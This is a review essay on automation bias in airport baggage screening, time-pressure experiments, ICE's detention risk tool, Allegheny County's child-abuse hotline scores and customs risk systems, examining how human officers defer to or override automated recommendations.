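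The groups found 93%, 92% and 90% of the explosives, and the differences were well within chance. These rates mean that, even if a group accepted every true alarm, it found at least 60% of the 16 explosives that the detector had not marked. The screeners in the 2022 experiment found 40% of unmarked explosives with easier images and 18% with harder ones. By the same reasoning, each group in the later experiment accepted at least 86% of the true alarms. Explosives were easier to recognise in the later experiment and nearly three times as common, and a larger share of the alarms was true. Professional screeners seem able to use a detector well, and to catch many of its misses, when they can judge the objects for themselves.

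It is less certain that the frames caused people to miss the knives. The published hit rates combine knife images that had a miscue with those that had none. If miscues caused the whole 8-point loss, the miscue-prone group, which had miscues on half of its knife images, must have lost about 16 points on those images. The multiple-failures group had miscues on only a quarter of its knife images but did about as badly, so it would have lost about 32 points on the images with miscues. If the frames merely drew the eye away, the loss on those images should be the same in both groups.

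Huegli and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern. In the miscue-prone group, every wrong alarm meant that there was a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag. Screeners may have noticed this during practice and started to treat a wrong alarm as a reason to look further. In the multiple-failures group, only half of the wrong alarms came with a threat elsewhere in the bag, so the connection was harder to learn. If this explanation is right, miscues did the most harm to screeners who could not predict them, and airport screeners can predict them even less. The experiment had no group without a detector, so it cannot show whether the screeners would have found more knives unaided.

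Response times do not settle whether screeners ended their search early. Those who did should have answered sooner, but response times did not differ significantly between the groups. However, inspecting the marked object also takes time, so a screener could spend as long on the image as anyone else and still spend less of that time on the corner containing the knife.

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), in which two members of the research team summarise the study, recommends clear instructions to inspect the whole image after every alarm. The research article also recommends sending every alarmed bag to secondary search. The experiment tested neither measure. Its participants already knew that a knife might lie outside the frame, and many still missed it, so a reminder alone may not help much.

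### Does this count as complacency?

The screeners distinguished correct alarms from incorrect ones very well, and those in the miscue-prone group followed miscues less often than those in the multiple-failures group. Huegli and colleagues argue that people who process alarms this actively are not complacent. They add that nobody could become complacent about a detector when only 48 of its 80 alarms were correct.

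This is convincing about how screeners respond to alarms. They did not accept whatever the detector marked, which agrees with the 2022 results. But the compliance score does not show whether they kept searching the rest of the image after rejecting a miscue, because a screener who then overlooks the knife gets the same score as one who finds it.

The figure of 48 correct alarms out of 80 also has little bearing on unmarked images. Each screener saw 454 of these, and 438 (96%) contained no explosive. A person could reasonably distrust this detector's alarms and still be too relaxed when it raised none. The results do not suggest that the screeners were too relaxed, since they found most of the unflagged explosives. This is better evidence against complacency than their handling of the alarms.

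### Students and mammography

Earlier experiments found larger effects. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) had students search greyscale X-ray images of luggage for knives with an aid that marked a location. According to Huegli and colleagues, the students benefited when the mark was correct but missed most of the knives when it was in the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues also review two mammography studies, by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) and Kunar and colleagues (2017), in which software marked possible cancers on the images. The participants, whom they describe as radiologists, benefited from correct marks, but less so when a mark was in one place and the cancer in another.

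Inexperience may have contributed to the students' results, but it cannot be the whole explanation if trained radiologists were vulnerable too. Huegli and colleagues suggest that colour helped their own participants because it makes prohibited items stand out in an X-ray image. The earlier studies used black-and-white images.

The kind of target may matter more. In the earlier studies, the aid and the person were looking for the same thing. A student who accepted a wrong mark believed the knife had been found and had no obvious reason to keep searching. In the 2025 experiment, a mark could only mean explosives, so the screeners still had to look for guns and knives whether or not they accepted it. If this explains the smaller effect, the effect may not stay small, because manufacturers now sell systems that mark guns and knives as well. Frankfurt Airport has introduced one, which Airport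 Industry-News' *Fraport deploys AI item detection systems at Frankfurt Airport* describes as the first at a European airport. Security staff there still make the final decision. Such a system can mark the wrong place as a knife while the real knife is somewhere else, as happened to the students in Goh and colleagues' study.

### Why rare threats are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the images are no harder. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It can happen because a searcher who almost never finds anything may stop looking sooner, and may also need more evidence before deciding that a suspicious object is a threat.

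The second change can have a large effect on its own. Take an officer with a d′ of 2.5 who considers one missed knife as bad as ten unnecessary searches and sets the ideal criterion for each level of prevalence. When 24% of bags hold a threat, this officer misses about 4% of the threats. The miss rate rises to about 22% at a prevalence of 3%, and to about 72% at 0.1%, though the officer's eyesight and knowledge stay the same. Treating a miss as equivalent to 1,000 searches would bring the 72% down to about 11%, so part of the remedy is for officers to take misses more seriously. This calculation leaves out shorter visual searches, which would add to the misses.

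The 2025 experiment used a threat prevalence of 24%, against 2–4% at airports, to provide enough threats for statistical tests. Huegli and colleagues therefore expect miscues to do more harm at work than they did in the laboratory. Another reason to expect this is that, in the miscue-prone group, every bag with a wrong alarm also contained a gun or knife. If 2% of the bags at a checkpoint contain a gun or knife, real or projected, and wrong alarms fall on bags at random, then about 98 of every 100 wrong alarms fall on bags with neither. Screeners there would learn from experience that once they have cleared the marked object, the bag is almost certainly harmless.

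Differences in prevalence may have affected the comparison between the groups. Guns and knives appeared in 14% of the unmarked images in the false-alarm-prone group but only 7% of those in the miscue-prone group, where half of the weapons were in marked images. Some of the knives that screeners missed could therefore have been in unmarked images they had less reason to search. This cannot be the main cause, because the multiple-failures group did no better even though 11% of its unmarked images contained weapons.

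The experiment exaggerated the danger in one respect, because miscues appeared on half of the knife images in one group and a quarter in another. A detector that mistakenly marks 7% of bags, regardless of what else is in them, would put a miscue on only about seven of every 100 bags with a knife. If detection fell by 16 percentage points on those bags, screeners would miss about one more knife in every 100. Even if they missed every knife that came with a miscue, the total would be seven. That maximum would be 20 at the 20% false-alarm rate of some current equipment, and fewer than five for scanners based on computed tomography, which may have false-alarm rates below 5%. These estimates are too low if cluttered bags both cause more false alarms and make knives harder to find, which seems likely. Still, a lower false-alarm rate limits the harm from miscues whatever the screener does.

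### Where screeners look

Recording eye movements could show which of these explanations is right. A screener who never looked at the knife stopped searching too soon or searched in the wrong places, while one who looked at it and still cleared the bag failed to recognise it or wanted more evidence. Huegli and colleagues did not record eye movements in their experiment and suggest that future research do so. They report that an eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) found that people using such aids look mainly at the marked areas.

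CASRA says it has run an eye-tracking experiment with a system that marks guns and knives in cabin baggage. The experiment was designed to measure how much detection improves when the system marks a threat correctly, whether detection suffers when the system misses one, and whether screeners concentrate less than they do without the system. The comparison with unaided work would fill the main gap in the 2025 study, and the recordings can show how long screeners looked at a threat they then missed. CASRA promised to share the results after the analysis, but neither its December 2025 newsletter nor *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), published in July, contains any. It is still unknown whether professional screeners search less when a system designed to detect knives has marked none.

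## What time pressure does to deference

Queues leave officers less time for each case. A common claim is that hurried officers defer more, accepting alarms they would otherwise question and clearing unmarked bags after a shorter look. One reason to expect this is that an officer with less time gathers less evidence from the image, so the alert makes up a larger share of what the officer knows. Another is that stress may push people from deliberate to intuitive decisions, as *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues, and accepting the machine's answer is quicker than checking it. Deferring more can be sensible when an officer has seen less, but doing so to avoid the effort of checking is automation bias.

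### When a hurried officer should defer more

The formula for the ideal cut-off divides by the officer's own d′, so a lower d′ pushes the cut-off further in whichever direction it already lay. The table assumes that the aid is right 93% of the time, as in the earlier calculations, and that hurry lowers the officer's d′ from 1.5 to 1.0. As before, k is the number of unnecessary searches that are as bad as one miss.

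| Prevalence | k | True alarms accepted, unhurried → hurried | False alarms accepted, unhurried → hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% → 99.9% | 83.5% → 98% |
| 1% | 1 | 28% → 7% | 2% → 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 83% → 79% | 29% → 42% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% → 99.9% | 84% → 98% |

If half the bags hold a threat, or if missing a threat is 100 times as bad as a needless search, an alarm alone justifies a search, and a hurried officer should act on nearly every alarm. But if 1% of bags hold a threat and both errors are equally bad, an alarm alone doesn't justify a search, and a hurried officer should dismiss more alarms, including true ones.

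The usual argument therefore predicts that time pressure will increase compliance only where officers already think an alarm is worth a search. The professional screeners in the 2022 experiment, who chose as if k were between about 1 and 3, might well dismiss more alarms when hurried.

The argument usually does predict more deference on unmarked bags. When half the bags hold a threat and k is 1, the ideal officer finds 16.5% of the threats the aid missed, but only about 2% once d′ falls to 1.0.

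A hurried officer does better by copying the system on every case if its errors do less harm than the officer's own. A system that does worse than an officer with ten seconds to decide may do better than the same officer with five. Even so, an ideal officer never does worse with more time, because they can always give the extra evidence little weight.

### Hurry as a cure for disuse

The best-known evidence that time pressure increases deference is a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises the experiment as showing that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid and did as well as it or better.

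*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment that varied both time pressure and the reliability of an automated aid. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and those under time pressure depended more on the aid. This dependence improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might be a way to stop people from underusing reliable systems.

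If people under time pressure do well only because they copy the machine, instructing them to follow it would achieve the same result without making their own judgement worse. The habit of copying may also persist after the time pressure ends. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) describes an experiment in which 72 university students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had been under time pressure in the first session kept following the aid in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it. They did well, but only because the aid was still accurate.

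Tunstall and Rice then varied the difficulty of the search. Time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people could find them without the aid and had little to gain from copying it.

### Luggage experiments with no gain from hurry

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to decide whether a greyscale X-ray image contained a gun or knife. Half of the images contained one. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants could see it only through a small window they moved with the mouse, which let the experimenters record how much of each image they searched. In half of the trials, participants first saw a red or green signal from an aid that was right 85% of the time.

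Participants with five seconds were right on 83.7% of the images, compared with 90.4% for those with ten. The extra errors were mostly missed threats, which rose by about 9 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4. On harmless images, the five-second group moved the window faster but uncovered less of the image before stopping. That group also did better when the threat was in the part of the image where most threats had appeared than when it was elsewhere, while the ten-second group did equally well in both cases. People short of time apparently searched where they expected to find a threat.

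The aid also shortened the search of harmless images, and one participant never searched any of them while the aid was on. But time pressure did not significantly increase the aid's effect on any measure (accuracy, d<sub>a</sub>, criterion, response time or amount searched). Rieger and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence that participants depended more on the aid under time pressure. They add that it made sense for participants to limit their reliance on the aid, because they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

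That defence applies better to the participants who had ten seconds than to those who had five. In each block of 60 images, the aid missed one of the 30 threats and raised eight false alarms. Averaged over trials with and without the aid, the five-second group missed about 15% of threats and raised false alarms on about 17% of safe images. Obeying every alarm would have cut their misses to about 3% and increased their false alarms to about 27%. If a miss is much worse than an unnecessary search, as it is at an airport, the five-second group deferred too little.

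Two features of the experiment could have hidden some deference. Rieger and colleagues excluded three people, all from the hurried group, who in the second half either gave no answers or decided without uncovering any of the image. If any of them were copying the aid, they were doing what the claim predicts. The researchers also counted a missing answer as "no threat". The hurried group needed more evidence before reporting a threat, which looks like the opposite of accepting alarms too readily, but this may be partly because they ran out of time.

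Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, with a highly reliable aid, an unreliable one or none. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and time pressure worsened performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after they inspected it, and time pressure worsened performance only for people without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. These results conflict with Rice and Keller's earlier findings.

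Later papers cite these experiments for opposite conclusions. *Stuck on Suggestions* lists them as evidence that people rely less on automation under time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, write that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations and treat this as evidence of over-reliance. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can accept many incorrect recommendations with or without time pressure but still accept fewer when under pressure.

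A further study by Rieger and Manzey, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, fits the claim better. Participants searched for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure lowered their sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less under time pressure, and also less with the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that they followed it without checking thoroughly. But participants using the aid were always less sensitive than the aid alone, so they must still have sometimes overruled it when it was right.

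### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

None of these results shows how often an alert changes somebody's mind, because measuring that requires a judgement made before the person sees the alert. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, collected such judgements from 129 members of the public recruited online. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's answer, knowing that the system was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer.

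| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Participants changed more answers when they had seen the faces for less time, nearly always to agree with the system. The paper's title calls this increased reliance, but Hua and colleagues point out that hurried participants made more mistakes at first and so disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. By a rough calculation from the published averages, participants gave way in just under half of these disagreements, whether they had two seconds or ten. Time pressure therefore increased deference mainly by creating more disagreements, and it made participants little more willing to give way in each one.

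They also weren't very good at choosing when to defer. Over the whole experiment, they gave up about half of their wrong answers when the system was right and about 40% of their right answers when it was wrong. They gave up 44% of their right answers to a wrong system with two seconds to decide and 31% with ten, as the claim predicts. But the system made only two errors at each time limit, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues say a longer experiment is needed to settle whether time pressure makes people accept more errors.

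*Stuck on Suggestions* applied a similar test to 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

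In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, a professional followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one. In 29, the professional followed it from wrong to right. The countdown made no difference to the number of changes from right to wrong, which was 19 in the 280 judgements made under time pressure and 19 in the 280 made without it.

The 7% is hard to interpret as a rate of automation bias. The 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate must have been higher among correct first judgements that were followed by wrong advice. But people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give different answers. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI.

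The number of harmful changes stayed the same under time pressure, but the professionals moved closer to the AI's figures. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the average shift was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. The paper also reports that overturned judgements were further from the truth under time pressure, by 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, that difference could easily be chance.

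In two experiments reported in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft studied people who assigned simulated drones to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants given 12 seconds detected fewer of the aid's errors than those given 25. That shows worse checking but not necessarily more deference, because hurried people may also have rejected more correct advice.

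Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated attack. They expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but the scenario is the only factor they report as affecting decisions. However, they counted attacks rather than agreement with the AI. The number of attacks could have stayed the same if hurried participants followed the AI more often both when it recommended attacking and when it advised against it. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when hurried, and less responsible when the AI had advised them.

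### Why the experiments disagree

Rieger and colleagues offer three reasons why they did not find what Rice and Keller found: the earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, their own aid was only moderately reliable, and their task was fairly easy. All three affect how much better the aid performs than the hurried person, because a tighter limit or a harder task makes the person perform worse, and a more reliable aid is right more often.

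In the face-matching experiment, the system was right on 92.3% of pairs, while participants given two seconds were right on 62.8%. In the 2021 luggage experiment, the aid scored 85% and the hurried group about 84%. People who could do nearly as well as the aid had little reason to copy it unless they cared more about misses than about false alarms. This is also consistent with the 2013 result on easy targets and with Hügli and colleagues' similar result for professional screeners.

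A large gap is evidently not enough, though. Rieger and Manzey used a highly reliable aid and a limit of 4.5 seconds, and time pressure still produced no overall benefit. The timing of the advice may explain part of this. People with an aid did no worse under time pressure when the advice came after their own inspection. The face-matching experiment used the same order, and viewing the faces for two seconds instead of ten lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on the first answer and 2 on the final one.

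One possible reason is that people who get the advice last have already finished searching, so the signal does not cut their search short. They may also have more time to think about it. Hua and colleagues removed the faces after two seconds but put no limit on the time to answer, so their participants had limited evidence but unlimited time to decide. An officer with a queue usually has little evidence and little time. Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments, so something other than the order may have contributed to the difference.

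The studies also use "reliance" to mean different things, including more agreement, more changed answers, less searching and better joint performance. People can change more answers without becoming more willing to defer, as in the face-matching experiment. They can also search less because they are short of time, not because they have the aid. The evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to defer in any given disagreement is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them worse at the task.

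### From countdowns to queues

Many airports allow about 15 seconds for an image, as Huegli and colleagues did in their 2025 experiment. The luggage experiments that varied time gave participants between 4.5 and 10 seconds, so even their most relaxed conditions were stricter than the airport limit. Novices in the 2021 experiment had ten seconds and took about 6.5 on average to clear a harmless image correctly, even though they had to search it through a small window. They would rarely have run out of time under a 15-second limit. At airports, the formal limit may matter less than queues that make screeners decide well before time runs out.

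Passport officers work to time targets, and Hua and colleagues cite reported processing times of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. People in experiments without time pressure typically take five or six seconds to compare two faces, so an officer could meet the target and still look for as long as they did. The time available for the comparison depends on what else the officer must check, and a laboratory task with only two faces leaves out those other checks.

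A countdown also does a poor job of reproducing the pressure of a queue. *Stuck on Suggestions* makes this point about hospitals, where the pressure comes from the number of cases and not from a clock on each one. In the laboratory, answering "threat" takes no longer than answering "no threat". At a checkpoint, every stopped bag adds to secondary search, and if that is already full, the whole lane slows down. Screeners who want to keep the queue moving therefore have a reason to dismiss alarms that is absent from most experiments. Hurry could make them rely more on the system when it is silent and comply less when it raises an alarm.

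Nobody appears to have tested how time pressure affects deference at working checkpoints. The luggage experiments that varied time seem to have used novices, and the experiments with professional screeners kept the time limit fixed. A direct test would compare how often the same screeners dismiss true alarms in busy and quiet hours. Real threats are too rare for that, so an airport would have to use test items. It would also have to spread them evenly over the day, because the bags, the staff and their fatigue change with the hour too.

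## Risk scores in customs, immigration and child-protection casework

Officers who use risk scores work from a file rather than an image, and the score concerns something they cannot see, such as the contents of a container, or something that has not happened yet, such as a missed court hearing. They seldom learn whether the score was right, and they hear about only one kind of error. Detention officers, for example, hear about releases that went wrong but not about people they detained unnecessarily.

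### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agencies usually know how often their officers agree with a tool, but this rate is a poor measure of deference because officers can reach the same decision without relying on the tool. Suppose a tool recommends detention in 90% of cases, and an officer who never reads the recommendation also detains 90% of people. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If both relied mainly on the same criminal record, they could agree in nearly all cases.

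To measure deference, one has to know what the officer would have done with the same file and a different recommendation:

effect of the recommendation = P(detain | tool recommends detention) − P(detain | tool recommends release), for the same files

An officer decides each file only once, so nobody can observe what the officer would have decided on the same file with a different recommendation or none. Comparing files that received different recommendations does not solve this, because the officer can often see the same reasons that led the tool to treat them differently. Randomly assigning which files or officers get the tool's output does solve it. A natural experiment relies instead on an outside event, such as a software update or a fault, that changes the output but not the files.

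Even a large effect is not proof of automation bias, because good advice should change some decisions.

### The tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. The software rates a person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high, and recommends a decision. An officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

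Until June 5, 2017, ICE's risk assessment tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On that day, ICE removed the release option and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool began recommending detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used this sudden change to estimate how much the tool influenced decisions.

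His method, regression discontinuity in time, fits one trend to the decisions before the change and another to those after it, then measures the gap between them on the day itself. In its simplest form:

y = α + τD + β₁t + β₂Dt + error

Here y is 1 if ICE releases the person and 0 if not, t is the number of days since the change, D is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and τ is the gap. The two trends account for gradual shifts in policy or in the kinds of people arrested, so the estimate is sound as long as nothing else that affects release changed abruptly at the same time.

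Releases, including release on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now made many more of them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing release option from that of changes ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

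Before the change, officers overrode almost none of the tool's detention recommendations (near-total compliance) but well over half of its release recommendations (reliance below 50%). By contrast, in one study that Hausman cites, judges in criminal cases overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. He suggests that ICE officers follow detention recommendations so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors.

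Earlier counts from New York, given in a court filing, *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), show why the method matters. They cover people whom the tool rated low in both flight risk and danger.

| Low-risk cases in New York | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 874 | 322 |
| Tool recommended release | 599 (69%) | 0 |
| ICE released the person | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
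| ICE set a bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| ICE detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The software does not explain the whole collapse in releases shown in this table, because ICE had begun to detain more low-risk people months earlier. In 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 low-risk people, all by June 5, but ICE released or set a bond for only 36 low-risk people that year. ICE must therefore have detained at least 112 of the 148 against the tool's recommendation.

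In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) report that the Department of Homeland Security told officers in February 2017 to treat all immigration violations alike. By May, the rate at which officers overrode the risk tool's recommendations for people who posed little danger to the public had risen from about 15% to almost 40%. The rate dropped in June, when the new version of the tool stopped recommending release. Officers agreed with the tool more often because ICE had changed it to match what they were already doing.

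The New York figures after the change are also hard to explain as supervisors following the tool's recommendations. In 2018, the tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people and referred the other 144 to a supervisor without recommending detention. ICE detained 158 of the 163, including at least 139 of those 144. Supervisors may have taken the loss of the release option as a sign of what management wanted, or they may have preferred detention anyway.

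### What officers wrote when they disagreed

ICE officers who disagree with the tool's risk rating must type an explanation, which leaves a record of their disagreement. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the software. With an early version, officers disagreed with about 33% of low-risk ratings and 18–20% of high-risk ones. With the version in use before the 2016 election, they disagreed with 18–20% of low-risk ratings and fewer than 2% of high-risk ones.

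Koulish and Calvo call this gap punitive bias, though some of it reflects differences between the cases. They used a statistical decomposition to estimate how much of the gap recorded case characteristics could explain. For the later version, the estimated gap was 18.6 percentage points, of which 9.9 were unexplained. They attribute the unexplained part to the officers' attitudes, but it would also include the effect of anything in the file that the dataset omits.

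The timing of the dissents is better evidence that attitudes mattered. Officer dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, while the software stayed the same. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on September 26, 2016. Over a 44-day period around that date, officers dissented from 26% of low-risk safety ratings, but the rate was 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. The tool could hardly have become so much less accurate in two days, though the daily samples are small and the effect only just reached statistical significance in the model.

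These dissents then affected the tool. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged how well the software worked by how often staff overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to make it agree with staff. By that measure, software that repeated officers' mistakes would still score well. The abstract of the later journal version of *The Human Factor* reports that larger gaps in dissent between low-risk and high-risk ratings led to more punitive scoring in later versions. For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the algorithm itself, and they argue that political preferences shaped its recommendations more than evidence of risk did.

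The ABA Journal reported that ICE responded to criticism of its 2017 software update by saying that deportation officers always make the final decision. That is formally correct, but the update still halved releases.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

The detention studies cannot show how often officers followed a mistaken recommendation, because nobody knows which recommendations were mistaken. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a closer test possible. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records on the children and adults involved. If the score for the risk that the county will have to remove a child from home reaches 18, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline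 it.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were often slightly wrong and sometimes badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared both the displayed and the corrected scores with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, excluding those on which the workers had no choice.

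The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the calls whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, up from 58% before the tool.

The workers also corrected many of the tool's errors. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Both groups had similar scores on the screen, so the workers must have used other information to tell them apart. The outcomes support their judgement, because social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

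Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had received the label by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of wrong labels, although each override needed approval. In the lower score ranges, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates. The 57% cannot all count as commission errors, because a call whose correct score is just below the threshold may still deserve an investigation. A fairer comparison would be with unlabelled calls that had the same correct score.

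Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the displayed score did not affect their decisions on these calls, which is puzzling because they had investigated far fewer such calls before they had the tool.

The workers may have succeeded partly because the fault did not distort scores at random. Replacing a count with zero changes the score only for families who had something on record, and a worker who saw a long history in the county database might have investigated such a family whatever the score. Workers might correct fewer scores in an experiment that distorted them at random.

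De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers were better able to resist automation bias because they could consult the original records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. The students in Skitka's NASA experiment showed automation bias even though they had access to correct information, but they were also busy with a tracking task. Hotline workers spend 25–35 minutes on a typical call and see the score only after entering the details of the case, so they have plenty of time to form their own view first.

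Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared senior workers, who had handled at least 300 calls before the tool's introduction and 300 after it, with junior workers, who had only ever worked with the tool. The junior workers' decisions followed the displayed score more closely, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated for the wrong scores. Closer agreement with the score therefore need not mean more automation bias, though a real difference in how well workers compensated may have been too small for the data to reveal.

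The fault lasted until February 2019, about two and a half years after the tool was introduced, and the workers did not know about it. They protected many families by overriding individual scores, but a worker who overrides a score cannot tell whether the error is an ordinary misprediction or part of a general fault. The county could have checked the overrides for unusual patterns that no single worker could see.

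### Customs inspectors with something to gain

A customs officer may ignore a correct warning because someone has bribed them to. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, studied inspectors in Madagascar, where the most common fraud is declaring goods at too low a value. A public-private company, GasyNet, scores every import declaration for risk. For about 6% of declarations, it also sends the inspector a detailed report on what the goods should cost.

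The company sends these reports mainly for suspicious declarations, so comparing declarations with and without a report would confuse the effect of the report with the effect of the risk. Chalendard and colleagues instead used differences between ports in how often declarations with the same risk score received a report. This method works only if those differences affect inspectors through the reports alone. On that assumption, a report made inspectors 21.7 percentage points more likely to record fraud and increased the tax collected by about 5%.

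Inspectors could have collected much more. Importers declared values that were on average 37% below the reference value in the report. Raising a declared value from 63% to 100% of the reference value would increase it by nearly 60%. Some reference values are presumably wrong, and international trade rules favour accepting the importer's invoice, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

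The pattern of inaction points to corruption. When more than $10,000 in tax was at stake, inspectors were less likely to record fraud, made smaller corrections and cleared the goods faster than they did for smaller shipments that were similarly undervalued. An honest inspector short of time would do the opposite. Inspectors earn about $11,000 a year, and a senior civil servant told the researchers that some receive more than $200,000 in informal payments. Fear may also play a part, since 31% of inspectors reported regular threats from traders.

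From October 2018 to February 2019, the researchers also ran a randomised trial on high-risk declarations. The customs risk unit had to write detailed comments for the inspector on one random selection, and on another it attached a notice that managers would check the inspector's work afterwards. Where inspectors had no GasyNet report, the detailed comments raised recorded fraud by 3.1 percentage points and tax by about 1%. Only comments with specific figures, such as prices or earlier transactions, had a significant effect.

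The monitoring notice led inspectors to scan more shipments but not to record more fraud or collect more tax. A written warning also makes an inspector easier to audit, so inspectors might respond to it out of caution rather than because they learned anything. The failure of monitoring alone suggests that the information in the comments had some value of its own. But the threat of monitoring may have been too weak to test this, since the trial coincided with an election that could have replaced the customs leadership, and only 6% of inspectors believed that the service punished unethical behaviour.

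Recorded fraud is also an imperfect measure of good judgement. At the main port, managers assess inspectors partly on how many declarations with a GasyNet report they find fraudulent, and inspectors receive 5–20% of the fines they impose. Inspectors therefore have a reason to agree with the report even when it is wrong. The study could not measure whether they used the reports to extort money from honest importers.

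### Removing the choice

Belgium has taken most decisions about which goods to inspect away from the officers who inspect them. For *Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police*, Lenjou (2025) spent three months with the Belgian customs administration, met more than 70 of its officers and interviewed 39 people inside and outside it. A central department in Brussels writes the risk profiles, regional teams refine the resulting selections, a control room schedules the inspections, and front-line officers carry them out. One officer said the front line "performs what the computer says".

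A regional director told Lenjou that customs officers may not inspect goods they find suspicious unless somebody has scheduled the inspection. These officers will miss whatever the system does not select, but this is hardly automation bias, because they have no authority to look further. The regional teams preserve some local knowledge, but the officers who open the containers no longer hold it.

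Officers also saw an advantage in the arrangement, because a criminal gang gains little by bribing an inspector who cannot choose which containers to open. Belgium has reduced the opportunity that inspectors in Madagascar seem to exploit, but has also made front-line officers less able to catch what the system misses.

It also makes the system harder to correct. Front-line officers complained that nobody explained why the system had flagged particular goods, and that the time allowed for an inspection included driving to the site and finding the goods. Central staff complained that the reports they got back often didn't explain why goods did or did not comply. An officer who doesn't know why the system flagged the goods, and has little time to inspect them, can't easily report whether the flag was correct. The interviews don't show how often these problems lead to a missed threat or a needless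 inspection.

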